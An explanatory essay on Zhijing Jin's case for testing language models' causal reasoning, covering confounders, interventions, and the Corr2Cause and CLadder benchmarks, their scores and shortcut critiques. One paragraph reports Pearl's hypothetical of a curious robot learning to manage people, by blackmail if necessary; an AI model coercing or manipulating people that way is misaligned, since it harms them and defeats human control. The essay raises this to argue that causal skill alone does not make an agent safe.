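# Zhijing Jin's case for using causal inference to test reasoning in language models

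## Jin's argument and the causal ideas behind it

Zhijing Jin is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who studies whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can reason about cause and effect. She began this work during her doctorate at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany and ETH Zurich, where she combined language processing with causal inference, a set of methods for working out what causes what and by how much (ELLIS, *Beyond the Thesis with Zhijing Jin*, 2025). The University of Toronto's *Zhijing Jin* profile page also lists her as a research scientist at the Max Planck Institute, and the slides from a June talk by Jin and Harrasse (2026) list her as director of EuroSafeAI.

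In November 2024, Jin described two uses of causal inference to Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, in the episode *Zhijing Jin on LLMs, Causality, and Multi-Agent Systems*. One is to find out whether a model understands causes, including the consequences of its own actions. The other is to find out which of the model's internal parts, or which stage of its training, causes its behaviour. Both draw on a problem statisticians faced in the last century, when they wanted to find out whether smoking causes cancer without forcing anyone to smoke.

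### Seeing and doing

A causal graph, or directed acyclic graph (DAG), is a diagram of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, with no loops. Two patterns in these graphs account for many misleading correlations. A confounder is a common cause of two variables. For example, *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) discusses data in which countries that eat more chocolate per head have more Nobel laureates per head, with a correlation of 0.791. The likely confounder is national wealth. A collider is a common effect of two variables. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of universities that once demanded more of women than of men. Admission then depends on both sex and ability, so among admitted students the women do better, even if the sexes do not differ in the population.

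An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside. Researchers write it do(X = x), to keep it apart from merely observing that X has the value x. The difference is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that half of all patients with some disease are severely ill, and that doctors mostly treat the severe cases:

| | Severe illness | Mild illness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all patients | 0.5 | 0.5 |
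| Share who get the treatment | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Recovery with treatment | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Recovery without treatment | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Call severity Z, treatment X and recovery Y. Of the treated patients, 80% are severely ill; of the untreated, 20% are. So the hospital's records show:

- P(Y | X = 1) = 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.50
- P(Y | X = 0) = 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.70

Treated patients recover less often. Yet within each column of the table the treatment adds 0.1 to the chance of recovery. Severity is a confounder here, since it makes both treatment and failure to recover more likely. To find what would happen if doctors treated everybody, or nobody, one weights the two groups by their share of all patients:

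- P(Y | do(X = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65
- P(Y | do(X = 0)) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55

The general rule, P(Y | do(x)) = Σ P(Y | x, z) P(z), summed over the values z of the confounder, is called back-door adjustment. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) explain why it works. A causal graph splits the joint probability of all variables into one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's direct causes. Intervening on X deletes X's own factor, here the doctors' habit of treating the severe cases, and leaves the other factors unchanged.

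Suppose instead that the arrow between severe illness and treatment points the other way, so that the treatment itself causes severe illness in 80% of the people who take it, against 20% of the people who do not. The hospital's records would be identical, but 0.50 against 0.70 would now be the true effect, and the treatment would be harmful. Because the records are the same in both cases, one has to know or assume which way the arrow points.

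Jin uses a real case of the first kind in her talks. More than half of the severe COVID-19 cases in Israel in August 2021 were among vaccinated people. Jin explains in her slides for *Multi-Agent LLMs to Assist Causal Reasoning in Science* that vulnerable people were more likely both to get the vaccine and to fall severely ill, so vaccinated and unvaccinated people have to be compared separately at each level of vulnerability.

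The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides causal questions into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. In The Peterman Post, he illustrated them with smoking. An association question asks how long smokers and non-smokers can be expected to live, based on observing both groups. An intervention question asks what would happen if someone were forced to smoke five packs a day. A counterfactual question asks how an alert 80-year-old man who smokes five packs a day would be if he had never smoked. Answering a question at one level requires assumptions from that level or a higher one, so experiments alone may not answer a counterfactual question. In the treatment example, a severely ill patient received the treatment and did not recover. Based on the figures in the table, her chance of recovering without it could be anything from 0 to 0.5, and even a perfect experiment on other patients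 would not narrow that range.

### The argument

Jin's case for testing models on causal reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. Decisions depend on the effects of actions.
2. Most of the available data are observational: they record what happened, without anyone having intervened.
3. A safe agent must first know the consequences of its actions and then judge them.
4. A model can recall causal facts and so appear to reason, which means that a test of reasoning has to take recall away.

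Jin (2024) concludes in her thesis, *Causality for Natural Language Processing*, that people need to know whether models can reason about causes before they trust AI agents inside decision-making systems. She still treats the question as open. Her February 2026 talk in Western University's *Western Bioinformatics Research Seminar Series* (2026) was titled "Can LLMs Achieve Causal Reasoning and Cooperation?"

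### Why prediction might not be enough

Filan questioned the first two premises. He pointed out that much of the field builds a probabilistic model of what will happen conditional on each action and picks the best action, without thinking in causal terms. He asked what the causal frame adds. Jin answered that observational data are abundant, but the data that matter for decisions are interventional. Her example was the American presidential election. Voters choosing between Harris and Trump wanted to know what each would bring about, but nobody had seen a world with Harris as president.

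Conditioning on an action can give the wrong answer when something missing from the model's data influenced both the action and its outcome. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game in which one box holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from records of the expert's choices that omit what the expert knew. When the model plays, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks either box with probability ½. If it then conditions on its own choice, it predicts the prize with certainty, because the chosen box always held the prize in the records. If it treats its choice as an intervention, it correctly predicts the prize with probability ½. The prize's location is a confounder because it affected both which box the expert chose and what the expert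 found.

Ortega and colleagues also describe cases where the ordinary approach works. If the model has all the information the expert had, conditioning and intervening give the same prediction. Engineers who speak of conditioning on an action also often treat the action as a switch that selects one of several distributions, which is already the correct calculation. So the reply to Filan should be that the causal frame matters when something hidden influenced the actions in the data. Language models seem especially exposed to this problem, since people who write about what they did rarely write down everything they knew.

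Richens and Everitt offer a more general defence of the first premise. They proved that an agent whose decisions stay close to optimal across a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The model's error shrinks to zero as the decisions approach the optimum. The theorem covers only tasks in which the agent's decision does not alter the environment it will be scored on, such as classification, so it leaves out the agents Jin worries about most, whose actions change their environment. A follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (2025), adds that an agent which optimises only for the immediate step need not learn how its actions change the world, and suggests that different abilities may require different degrees of causal knowledge. These results also do not cover what an agent can put into words, so a system could act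 on a causal model and still fail a written exam on causation.

The second premise is weaker for text than for other data. Hospital records are observational, but language models are also trained on articles that physicians wrote after running trials. Zečević and colleagues call this a loophole in the theorem behind Pearl's ladder. A Wikipedia sentence stating that temperature falls with altitude contains the causal conclusion, and a model can learn it like any other pattern of words. Pearl agrees, and told The Peterman Post that models stay within the rules of the ladder because they are trained on data that human authors have already interpreted.

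A system can even learn how to experiment from passive data. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to imitate an expert who intervened on each of five variables in turn and then used the results to push a chosen variable as high as possible. Variable D never affected variable E in the training examples, even indirectly, but it strongly affected E in the test, and the agent discovered and used the link. To do this, it had to intervene during the test rather than only observe. Its choices matched the optimal strategy more closely than they matched strategies based on correlation. A language model also generalised such strategies from a prompt containing worked experiments and explanations.

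The second premise holds only in a narrower form, though that form is still important. Text supplies causal answers that somebody has already found and written down. Jin and colleagues make roughly this point when they observe that a training corpus will not cover every causal relation and more often records which things occur together. To answer a new causal question, a model must either run an experiment or reason from the correlations it has.

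### Knowing and then deciding

Jin told Filan that she sees a lot of safety work as a two-step process of "first knowing and then deciding." An agent first works out what will happen if it does A or B. A "moral module" or a reward model then judges what each outcome means for other people and for society. In August 2025 she returned to the theme with Alex Molak in *The Causal Gap: Truly Responsible AI Needs to Understand the Consequences*, an episode of the Causal Bandits podcast. One topic was whether causality is necessary for moral reasoning.

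Causal reasoning seems necessary, at least for an agent with any power to do harm, even if actions are judged by rules rather than results. One might be able to keep a promise without forecasting anything, but an agent that cannot tell what kills will get little use from a rule against killing.

Causal skill is not enough to make an agent safe. Pearl imagines a robot with a child's curiosity and urge to control its surroundings, including the people in them. He expects such a robot to learn how to manage people, by blackmail if necessary, and it would understand consequences very well. Causal skill makes an agent more capable of both good and harm, so the safety in Jin's scheme has to come from the second step. Her statement for the Future of Life Institute's *Zhijing Jin* fits this reading, since she lists her causal benchmarks under scientific reasoning and alignment through moral reasoning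 as a separate interest.

Her simulations provide a better argument for testing the first step by itself. She and her colleagues put several language-model agents in a village with a shared resource, told them its limit and how fast it replenished, and let them harvest, talk and plan through a simulated year. Many of the groups used up the resource early. The collapse alone does not show whether the agents failed to foresee it or foresaw it and harvested anyway, and the two problems would need quite different remedies.

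### Recall and reasoning

The fourth premise rests on a distinction between causal knowledge and formal causal reasoning. Jin and colleagues' example of causal knowledge is the common knowledge that touching a hot stove burns. Formal causal reasoning, which they also call pure causal inference, applies rules to the given information to reach a conclusion, whatever the variables stand for. One such rule is that a correlation between A and B does not by itself imply that A causes B. In her slides, Jin contrasts "Why is ground wet?", which common sense can answer, with whether a higher minimum wage affects employment, which requires data.

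Zečević and colleagues hold that language models have only knowledge of causal facts. They call the models "causal parrots" and conjecture that a model answers a causal question correctly only because its training text contained the fact and reciting it was the best way to reduce training error. They concede that proving this would require tracing the facts through the training data, which is nearly infeasible, so they tested only how well models answer causal questions.

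Their results do not all favour the conjecture. They gave models short chains of the form "X causes Y, Y causes Z" and asked what causes what, sometimes with invented words such as "Quab" and "Blaong". Without worked examples, GPT-3 got none of the six invented-word questions right. GPT-4 got all six, although it could not have learned from text what a Quab causes. Its only two mistakes in the full set of fifteen were on questions about real things, such as melting poles, where it brought in outside assumptions. Following two causal links takes very little reasoning, and a model may well have learned the pattern from text. Still, the strong claim that models can only recite facts looks wrong even on this evidence from 2023. GPT-4's mistakes also support Jin's premise in an unexpected way, since causal knowledge can distort a test of reasoning by lowering the score as well as by raising it.

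Kıcıman and colleagues, also in 2023, studied much the same ability and saw value in it. They gave models pairs of variable names, without any data, and asked which one causes the other. *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2024) reports that the models did better than statistical algorithms that work from the data. Lampinen and colleagues describe the proposal that a model's knowledge could serve as a prior, a starting assumption about the causal graph which data can then correct. Such a prior is valuable because, as the treatment example shows, data alone may not determine the direction of an arrow.

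So the two camps disagree less about what models do than about how valuable it is. In *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Bauer and colleagues (2023) make a sensible distinction between answering from existing causal knowledge, which models could do as a panel of domain experts would, and discovering new knowledge, which they could not yet do satisfactorily. Recall is enough for someone who asks whether smoking causes cancer. Jin's premise matters for someone with fresh data on a new drug, who cannot use recall.

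There are several ways to keep a model from answering causal questions by recall. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) reports that models have memorised popular test graphs, and calls for new ones drawn from science published after a model's training. Pearl would go further and give the system raw patient data and experiments to run. Jin instead keeps the questions in text but removes the facts a model could recall. Corr2Cause, her test of inferring causes from correlations, uses letters for variables, and CLadder, her test of calculating causal effects, sets its questions in self-contained hypothetical worlds. A model may still have learned the rules of causal inference from a textbook, but that doesn't undermine the tests, because by formal reasoning Jin means applying known rules to new information. However, a model that fails on letters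 may still give good advice about a familiar topic such as smoking.

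## Inferring causes from correlations: the Corr2Cause test

In each Corr2Cause question, a model has to decide whether a causal claim follows from a list of correlations among lettered variables. In one of the simplest questions, A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other. The claim that A directly causes C does follow, although someone who has only learned that correlation does not imply causation would probably say it doesn't. Jin and colleagues worked out the right answers using causal discovery, the branch of statistics that finds which causal graphs fit a set of observed correlations and independences.

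### From correlations to graphs

A causal graph determines which variables can correlate. A path is any route between two variables along the arrows, whichever way they point, and two variables can correlate only if an open path connects them. When no variable is held fixed, a path is open unless it contains a collider. Holding fixed a confounder or an intermediate step on a path closes that path, which is why comparing equally ill patients removed the distortion in the treatment example. Holding fixed a collider, or an effect of one, can open the path, as it did among the admitted students. Two variables are d-separated by a set of variables if no path between them is open when that set is held fixed.

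Under the standard assumptions, variables that are d-separated in the graph are independent in the data. Causal discovery also needs the converse, called faithfulness, which says that variables that are independent in the data are d-separated in the graph. Faithfulness fails when two effects cancel exactly. If exercise lowered weight directly but raised it by the same amount through appetite, the two would be uncorrelated even though exercise affects weight in two ways. Exact cancellation should be rare, and Jin and colleagues, like most researchers in the field, assume it doesn't happen.

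Different graphs can imply the same independences. Such graphs form a Markov equivalence class, and observational data alone is not enough to distinguish them. They link the same pairs of variables and share every collider whose two causes are not directly linked.

The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, finds the class in four steps:

1. Draw a line between every pair of variables.
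2. Remove the line between any two variables that are independent, either outright or with some set of other variables held fixed. Record that set.
3. Look for triples X–Z–Y in which X and Y have no line between them. If Z is not in the set recorded for X and Y, then Z is a collider, so point both lines at Z.
4. Point any other line whose opposite direction would create a loop or a new collider of this kind. The procedures for this step are known as Meek's rules.

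Any line still without an arrowhead can point either way within the class.

In the opening question, step 2 removes the line between A and B. Because A and B are independent when C is not held fixed, C is a collider and the graph must be A → C ← B. The claim "A directly causes C" is therefore valid. In Jin and colleagues' example, if eating junk food and watching television were independent and each correlated with obesity, junk food would have to be a cause of obesity.

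Now suppose that all three variables correlate, but A and B are independent given C. Step 2 again removes the line between A and B, but C is now in the recorded set, so it cannot be a collider. Three graphs fit: A → C → B, A ← C ← B and A ← C → B. A causes C only in the first, so the correlations do not establish that A causes C. The claim is therefore invalid, though it may still be true.

Both answers depend on the assumption, stated at the start of every question, that the variables form "a closed system" with no hidden variables. Without that guarantee, a hidden variable U that causes both A and C would produce the correlations of the first case through A ← U → C ← B, even though A does not cause C. Real data rarely come with that guarantee, so the test covers an easier problem than most scientists face.

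### How Jin and colleagues built the test

They generated every distinct graph of two to six variables, 6,325 in total, and grouped them by the independences they imply into 2,376 equivalence classes. For each class, a program turned the correlations and independences into English sentences. It then produced six kinds of claim about each pair of variables:

- A directly causes B.
- B directly causes A.
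- A causes B indirectly.
- B causes A indirectly.
- A and B have a common effect (a collider).
- A and B have a common cause (a confounder).

A claim counts as valid only if it holds in every graph of the class. The test has 207,972 questions, of which 18.57% have the answer "valid". Valid claims are much rarer in small graphs. None of the 12 two-variable questions has a valid claim, since a single correlation doesn't determine the direction of an arrow. Only three of the 90 three-variable questions do, and all three come from the graph A → C ← B. Their claims are that A causes C, that B causes C, and that A and B have a common effect.

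### The 2023 results

About 15% of the claims in the test set are valid, so a program that always answered "invalid" would be right 84.77% of the time. Jin and colleagues therefore report the F1 score for the answer "valid", which would be zero for such a program. Precision (P) is the share of a model's "valid" answers that are correct, recall (R) is the share of valid claims that the model labels "valid", and F1 = 2PR / (P + R), usually multiplied by 100.

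Always answering "valid", however, gives an F1 of about 26.4 (2 × 0.1523 / 1.1523), since recall is 1 and precision is 0.1523. This is a more demanding baseline than the 20.38 that Jin and colleagues report for uniform guessing. Their figure also looks too low, because uniform guessing should identify about half of the valid claims and score about 23, whereas their random guesses identified only 31% of them.

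They tested 17 models in 2023, on a test set about twice its present size of 1,162 questions because duplicates had not yet been removed. The best score was 33.38, from BART MNLI, a small model specialised in judging whether one sentence follows from another. GPT-4 scored 29.08. Seven of the 17 models scored higher than they would have by always answering "valid", but five of those seven gave that answer to roughly four-fifths of the questions or more, so only BART MNLI and GPT-4 can really be said to have done better.

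Even GPT-4's score seems to reflect habit more than inference. GPT-4 accepted none of the valid claims of direct causation. It accepted every valid claim of a common cause, but only 11.5% of the common-cause claims it accepted were valid. Applying the slogan "correlation does not imply causation" to every question and always suspecting a confounder could produce this pattern.

The prompt limited models to answering "Yes" or "No", which left no room to work through a four-step algorithm. To check whether this explained the failure, Jin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 two worked examples and asked it to think step by step. Its score rose from 21.69 to 25.44, still below the score for always answering "valid".

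Jin told Filan in November 2024 that off-the-shelf models, including some of the latest GPT models, were "maybe only marginally above random", which was a fair summary of these results. When Filan asked what else such models would be bad at, she said that chatbots tend to answer an important question with a list of five factors instead of identifying the actual problem. That may be true, but the test's yes-or-no questions about lettered variables provide little evidence for it.

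### Training on the test

Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the task, greatly raised the scores. After training on about 206,000 Corr2Cause questions, RoBERTa-Large MNLI, another model specialised in inference between sentences, scored 94.74. Jin and colleagues then changed the test questions without changing their meaning. RoBERTa-Large MNLI's score fell to 55.45 when they reworded the claims, for instance from "directly causes" to "directly affects", and to 67.87 when they reversed the alphabet, so that A, B, C became Z, Y, X. Another model, GPT2-Large, dropped from 94.29 to 31.99 with the new letters.

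The models had apparently learned shortcuts, surface patterns that predict the answer. Jin and colleagues found that phrases such as "a cause for" correlated with the answer "invalid", because claims of indirect causation are rarely valid. The order of the letters naming the variables may have been another shortcut. To avoid loops, the program that generated the graphs allowed arrows only from earlier variables to later ones. If the letters follow the same order, a model can learn that D never causes A without using the correlations. Reversing the alphabet would make that rule wrong every time.

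In *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) shuffle the variable names in their training data to prevent this. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 66,603 causal questions of other kinds, mostly calculations, and its Corr2Cause score rose from 32.3 to 47.7. The training included no Corr2Cause questions, so the gain is unlikely to come from shortcuts specific to that test. The score is still low, but the gain is better evidence of a general skill than RoBERTa's score of 94.74.

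### What changed after 2023

The next large gains came from prompts. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) introduced PC-SubQ, which divides the PC algorithm into eight subquestions, each with worked examples, and includes earlier answers in the prompts for later subquestions. It beat every other prompting method they tried on all five models they tested, including a prompt that simply suggested using the PC algorithm. With PaLM 2, a Google model, renaming the variables in the worked examples did not lower the score, and rewording the examples lowered it only slightly. Accuracy was close to 100% on graphs of up to four variables and fell on graphs of five or six.

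In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. They tried one prompt that outlined the whole PC algorithm, and then four separate prompts, one each for the lines, the colliders, the remaining arrows and the claim. In *Structured Thinking Matters*, Sun, Nogueira and Silva (2025) compared the bare yes-or-no question of 2023 with a two-stage prompt that had the model write down a graph of the correlations before answering. In a follow-up, *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*, Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) added full instructions for the PC algorithm and had the model write down the whole equivalence class before judging the claim.

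The table gives the F1 scores. Those for GPT-4 and PaLM 2 come from the original, larger test set.

| Model | Source | Algorithm not explained | Explained in one prompt | Work split into stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Jin and colleagues | 29.1 | – | – |
| PaLM 2 | Sgouritsa and colleagues | 30 | – | 64 |
| Qwen3-32B | Sun and colleagues, 2025 | 32.7 | – | 48.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar | – | 64.6 | 79.8 |
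| o3-mini | Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar | – | 66.3 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Sun and colleagues, 2026 | – | 77.5 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Sun and colleagues, 2026 | – | 85.4 | 88.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Sun and colleagues, 2026 | – | 85.4 | 87.4 |

The high scores are not directly comparable with those of 2023, because the prompts that produced them explain the method. No model in the table has a score both for the bare question and for a single prompt that explains the algorithm, so subtracting one column from another does not give the effect of the explanation. Scores have changed little in the setting closest to that of 2023. Qwen3-32B scored 32.7 on the bare question, and it scored 34.5 when Dai and colleagues ran it without instructions and with extended reasoning turned off.

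Better prompts cannot be the whole explanation, though. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar note that most of the models in the PC-SubQ study stayed below 50 even with eight guided steps, while o3-mini reached 66 with one prompt. By 2026, GPT-5.4-mini gained only about three points from writing the graph down first. The newer models can evidently carry out an algorithm once they know which one to use, which counts as formal causal reasoning in Jin's sense. It is still uncertain how often they would choose the right method unprompted.

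The new scores also drop much less when the questions change. In single runs by Sun and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B scored 86.4 on the ordinary questions, 82.8 with renamed variables and 84.2 with reworded claims. RoBERTa lost 27 and 39 points on the same two changes. To test whether the model used its graph, Sun and colleagues hid the correlations and swapped in a different valid graph that reversed the correct answer. The model switched to the new answer in 90% of cases. This is fairly strong evidence that the model gets its answer from the graph instead of just adding a graph to a guess.

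The studies disagree about where the remaining errors arise. In Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar's four stages, o3-mini was nearly perfect at finding the lines and the colliders, but its F1 fell to 95 for the remaining arrows and to 84 for judging the claim. When Sun and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B correct graphs for a subset of questions, most of its errors disappeared, so its main difficulty was building the graph. The studies may disagree because different models have different weak points.

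Roy and Parbhoo (2026) argue in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* that the failure is fundamental. They prove that a class of predictors cannot reliably separate causal graphs with nearly identical correlations, and argue that fine-tuned and prompted language models belong to that class. They also report that GLM-5.1, a reasoning model, scored 34.2 when asked directly and 93.2 when an external program asked it about the effects of interventions and used its answers to choose among candidate graphs.

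There are good reasons to doubt the argument. Under the rules of Corr2Cause, the graphs V1 → V2 → V3 and V1 ← V2 → V3 belong to the same equivalence class, so every claim gets the same label for both, yet the argument's leading example treats them as needing opposite labels. Its extended test, with up to 24 variables, contains only invalid claims, so a program that always answered "invalid" would get a perfect score. Models with knowledge of the algorithm already score above 85 on the original test without any external program. AI systems have since produced computer-checked proofs of open problems in mathematics, so the 2023 scores don't establish a fixed limit on what such systems can deduce.

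### Ambiguous wording

Some of the remaining errors may come from the questions themselves. Sun and colleagues print a five-variable test question with the claim that A and C have a common effect. In every graph that fits, both A and C cause D, so the claim is valid. But A also causes C directly. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar define a collider more narrowly, as a common effect of two variables with no direct link between them, and under that definition the answer would be "invalid". The question adds "i.e., common effect" after the word "collider", so the official label is the better reading, but a model that follows the narrower definition would be marked wrong.

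The wording for indirect causes is harder to defend. The template is "A causes something else which causes B", but Jin and colleagues define this relation to exclude direct causes. In the same five-variable graph, A causes C, C causes D, and A also causes D directly. "A causes something else which causes D" is therefore true of that graph, but its label under the definition would be "invalid". A model that reasoned perfectly and took the sentence literally would be marked wrong.

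## Calculating causal effects: the CLadder test and real studies

Unlike Corr2Cause, CLadder, which Jin and colleagues also published in 2023, gives the model the causal graph. The model must use the graph, usually with some probabilities, to answer a yes-or-no question about causes and effects.

### From graph to story problem

A program builds each question from a causal graph, a question type and a set of probabilities. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) explains that a causal engine calculates the answer and a template turns the other parts into a short story. For the treatment example, the story would state that severity affects both treatment and recovery and that treatment affects recovery. It would also contain the probabilities and the question of whether treatment will increase the chance of recovery. The engine would calculate that the probability of recovery rises from 0.55 to 0.65 and record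 "yes".

CLadder's ten question types cover the three levels of Pearl's ladder. In the table, X is a possible cause and Y is the outcome.

| Question type | What the model must work out | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal probability | How likely Y is overall | Association |
| Correlation | Whether Y is more likely among cases with X | Association |
| Explaining away | Whether, given a common effect, one cause makes the other less likely | Association |
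| Average treatment effect | Whether setting X for everybody would raise Y | Intervention |
| Back-door adjustment | Whether to compare cases overall or group by group | Intervention |
| Collider bias | Whether X affects Y, given a correlation among selected cases | Intervention |
| Effect of treatment on the treated | How the people who got X would have fared without it | Counterfactual |
| Natural direct effect | How much X changes Y without going through an intermediate step | Counterfactual |
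| Natural indirect effect | How much X changes Y through the intermediate step alone | Counterfactual |
| Deterministic counterfactual | Whether Y would have happened had X been different, under fixed rules | Counterfactual |

These levels follow Pearl's definitions. Explaining away only compares observed frequencies, and the effect of treatment on the treated concerns what would have happened to treated people if they had not been treated. Some later papers nonetheless classify both as interventional.

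*CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2025) gives an example of collider bias in which talent and effort both affect admission to elite institutions. Among admitted students, talent and effort have a correlation of -0.66. The correct answer to "Does talent affect being hard-working?" is still no, because selecting admitted students created the correlation. To keep models from relying on recall, some CLadder stories replace a variable with an unrelated one ("full moon affects vaccination rate") and others use invented words ("zory affects gwet").

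Jin and colleagues also wrote a prompt for the test, CausalCoT, which takes the model through the steps of a formal causal inference, including writing down the graph and picking the question type from a list. Like PC-SubQ for Corr2Cause, it gives the model a procedure to follow. According to Vamosi and Forkert, GPT-4 with chain-of-thought prompting scored 70.40% on the original test and 62.05% on the counterfactual questions. They ran a version of CausalCoT on all 10,112 questions and got 84.16% from the reasoning model Qwen3-32B and 78.03% from a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. When the two models criticised each other's answers, the scores rose to 89.41% and 87.45%.

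### A simple program that scores 87%

Clarke, Karn and colleagues (October 2026) asked in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* what such scores prove. They used CLadder's generator to make 9,866 new questions, so that no model could have memorised the individual items. GPT-4 got 71.0% right and GPT-5.5 got 81.4%, or 94.7% with extended reasoning.

They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on surface features of the questions. These included the length of the text, the first, second and last probabilities, and the presence of words such as "increase". The classifier scored 86.8% without any representation of a causal graph.

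Suppose a story gives a 40% chance of recovery without a drug and a 60% chance with it, and asks whether the drug will increase the chance of recovery. One shortcut for a program is to compare the two numbers, find the word "increase" and answer "yes". In Clarke and colleagues' data, comparing the first two probabilities is enough to answer nearly all questions about average treatment effects, including some that list seven probabilities.

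Without a confounder, this comparison is also the correct calculation. A test of causal reasoning therefore needs many questions on which the comparison gives the wrong answer, as comparing overall recovery rates does in the treatment example. CLadder evidently has too few of these questions, since Qwen2.5-3B, a small model that scored 52.1% on the whole test, got 87.6% of the average-treatment-effect questions right.

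Models can also learn CLadder's patterns from examples. Clarke and colleagues trained four open models on public CLadder questions. The models scored between 52.1% and 63.9% before training, and all four passed 80% after 2,000 examples and 94% after 16,000. The small models improved about as fast as the large one. Since CLadder data has spread through many public repositories, recent commercial models may well have trained on it. New questions from the same generator don't solve this problem, because a model can learn the generator's patterns without memorising any of the questions.

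An earlier study was more reassuring about CLadder. In *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on the wording of 19 benchmarks and could predict answers noticeably better than chance on nine. Clarke and colleagues report that CLadder was among the least exploitable in that study. The two findings are compatible because Pacchiardi and colleagues mainly used counts of single words and word pairs, which cannot capture whether one probability is larger than another. Clarke and colleagues gave their classifier that comparison directly.

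### Do the models use the shortcuts?

Clarke and colleagues conclude that the most likely explanation for the high scores of recent models is that they exploit patterns learned from CLadder data. A shortcut that exists is not necessarily one that a model uses, however, and their own results by question type fit the explanation poorly:

| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 with reasoning |
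|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal probability | 93.8 | 82.8 | 98.9 |
| Correlation | 90.4 | 70.5 | 94.2 |
| Explaining away | 92.2 | 97.4 | 98.3 |
| Average treatment effect | 96.8 | 96.2 | 99.6 |
| Back-door adjustment | 62.2 | 82.4 | 92.4 |
| Collider bias | 100.0 | 56.9 | 94.5 |
| Effect of treatment on the treated | 99.0 | 81.6 | 88.6 |
| Natural direct effect | 81.2 | 80.2 | 89.6 |
| Natural indirect effect | 81.5 | 79.0 | 93.3 |
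| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6 | 70.1 | 94.0 |
| All questions | 86.8 | 81.4 | 94.7 |

Collider bias questions have the easiest shortcut. The answer is always "no" if the question is whether X affects Y, and always "yes" if it is whether X does not affect Y. GPT-5.5 scored only 56.9% on them without reasoning, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69.7% even with reasoning, though a model that had learned CLadder's patterns should get almost all of them right. On deterministic counterfactuals, by contrast, the random forest did no better than chance, while GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.0%.

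Extended reasoning also raised GPT-5.2's score from 76.3% to 91.7%. Exposure to CLadder can't easily explain the gain, since the same model produced both scores. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) offers some independent evidence that reasoning helps. Its models were trained on a separate set of counterfactual problems, then tested on CLadder's deterministic ones. Those trained to reason before answering did significantly better than those trained to answer directly, although the direct-answer models did better on a harder set of counterfactuals.

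Clarke and colleagues found further evidence in a check on the original CLadder questions. In the "easy" set, the causal effects in each story point in a consistent direction, and in the "hard" set the directions are reversed. A model that had memorised the direction of the effects in each story should do badly on one of the sets. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.2% on the easy set, 94.5% on the hard set, and 94.1% on stories with nonsense variables.

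Clarke and colleagues' main evidence about what models use comes from deleting parts of the questions. When they removed the background conditions, the description of the graph, or both, five leading models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Formal reasoning requires a graph, so the small loss could mean that the models weren't reasoning formally, or that they inferred the graph from what remained. The new questions kept their ordinary variable names, and a model can often guess from a story about talent, effort and admission which variables cause which. The remaining probabilities also show which variables depend on which. Repeating the deletion on stories with nonsense variables would remove the clues in the names.

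Clarke and colleagues also removed the first probability, the second probability, or all the probabilities. The models still scored 11 to 21 points above the 50% they expected from chance. That expectation is too strict. Someone who learns that 90% of treated patients recovered, and nothing about the others, can sensibly bet that the treatment helped. Some answers also don't depend on the numbers. In a graph where X and Y are connected only through a shared effect, X never affects Y, and working this out from the graph is causal reasoning. In other stories, ordinary causal knowledge makes one answer more likely. The deletions show that models guess well when information is missing, but they are weak evidence about how models answer the complete questions.

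The models' sensitivity to single words is more troubling. In one question about a marginal probability, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" took GPT-5.2 from 100% correct over repeated runs to about 0%. It answered a nearly identical question correctly only 8% of the time, even before any words were deleted. These runs apparently used GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning, and with reasoning it got 99.1% of marginal questions right. The result is therefore good evidence that immediate answers are fragile, but much weaker evidence that answers are fragile when a model reasons first.

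Clarke and colleagues argue that real skill should carry over to CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. The commercial models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The random forest scored 79.1%, which suggests that CounterBench also has shortcuts and that the commercial models were not using them.

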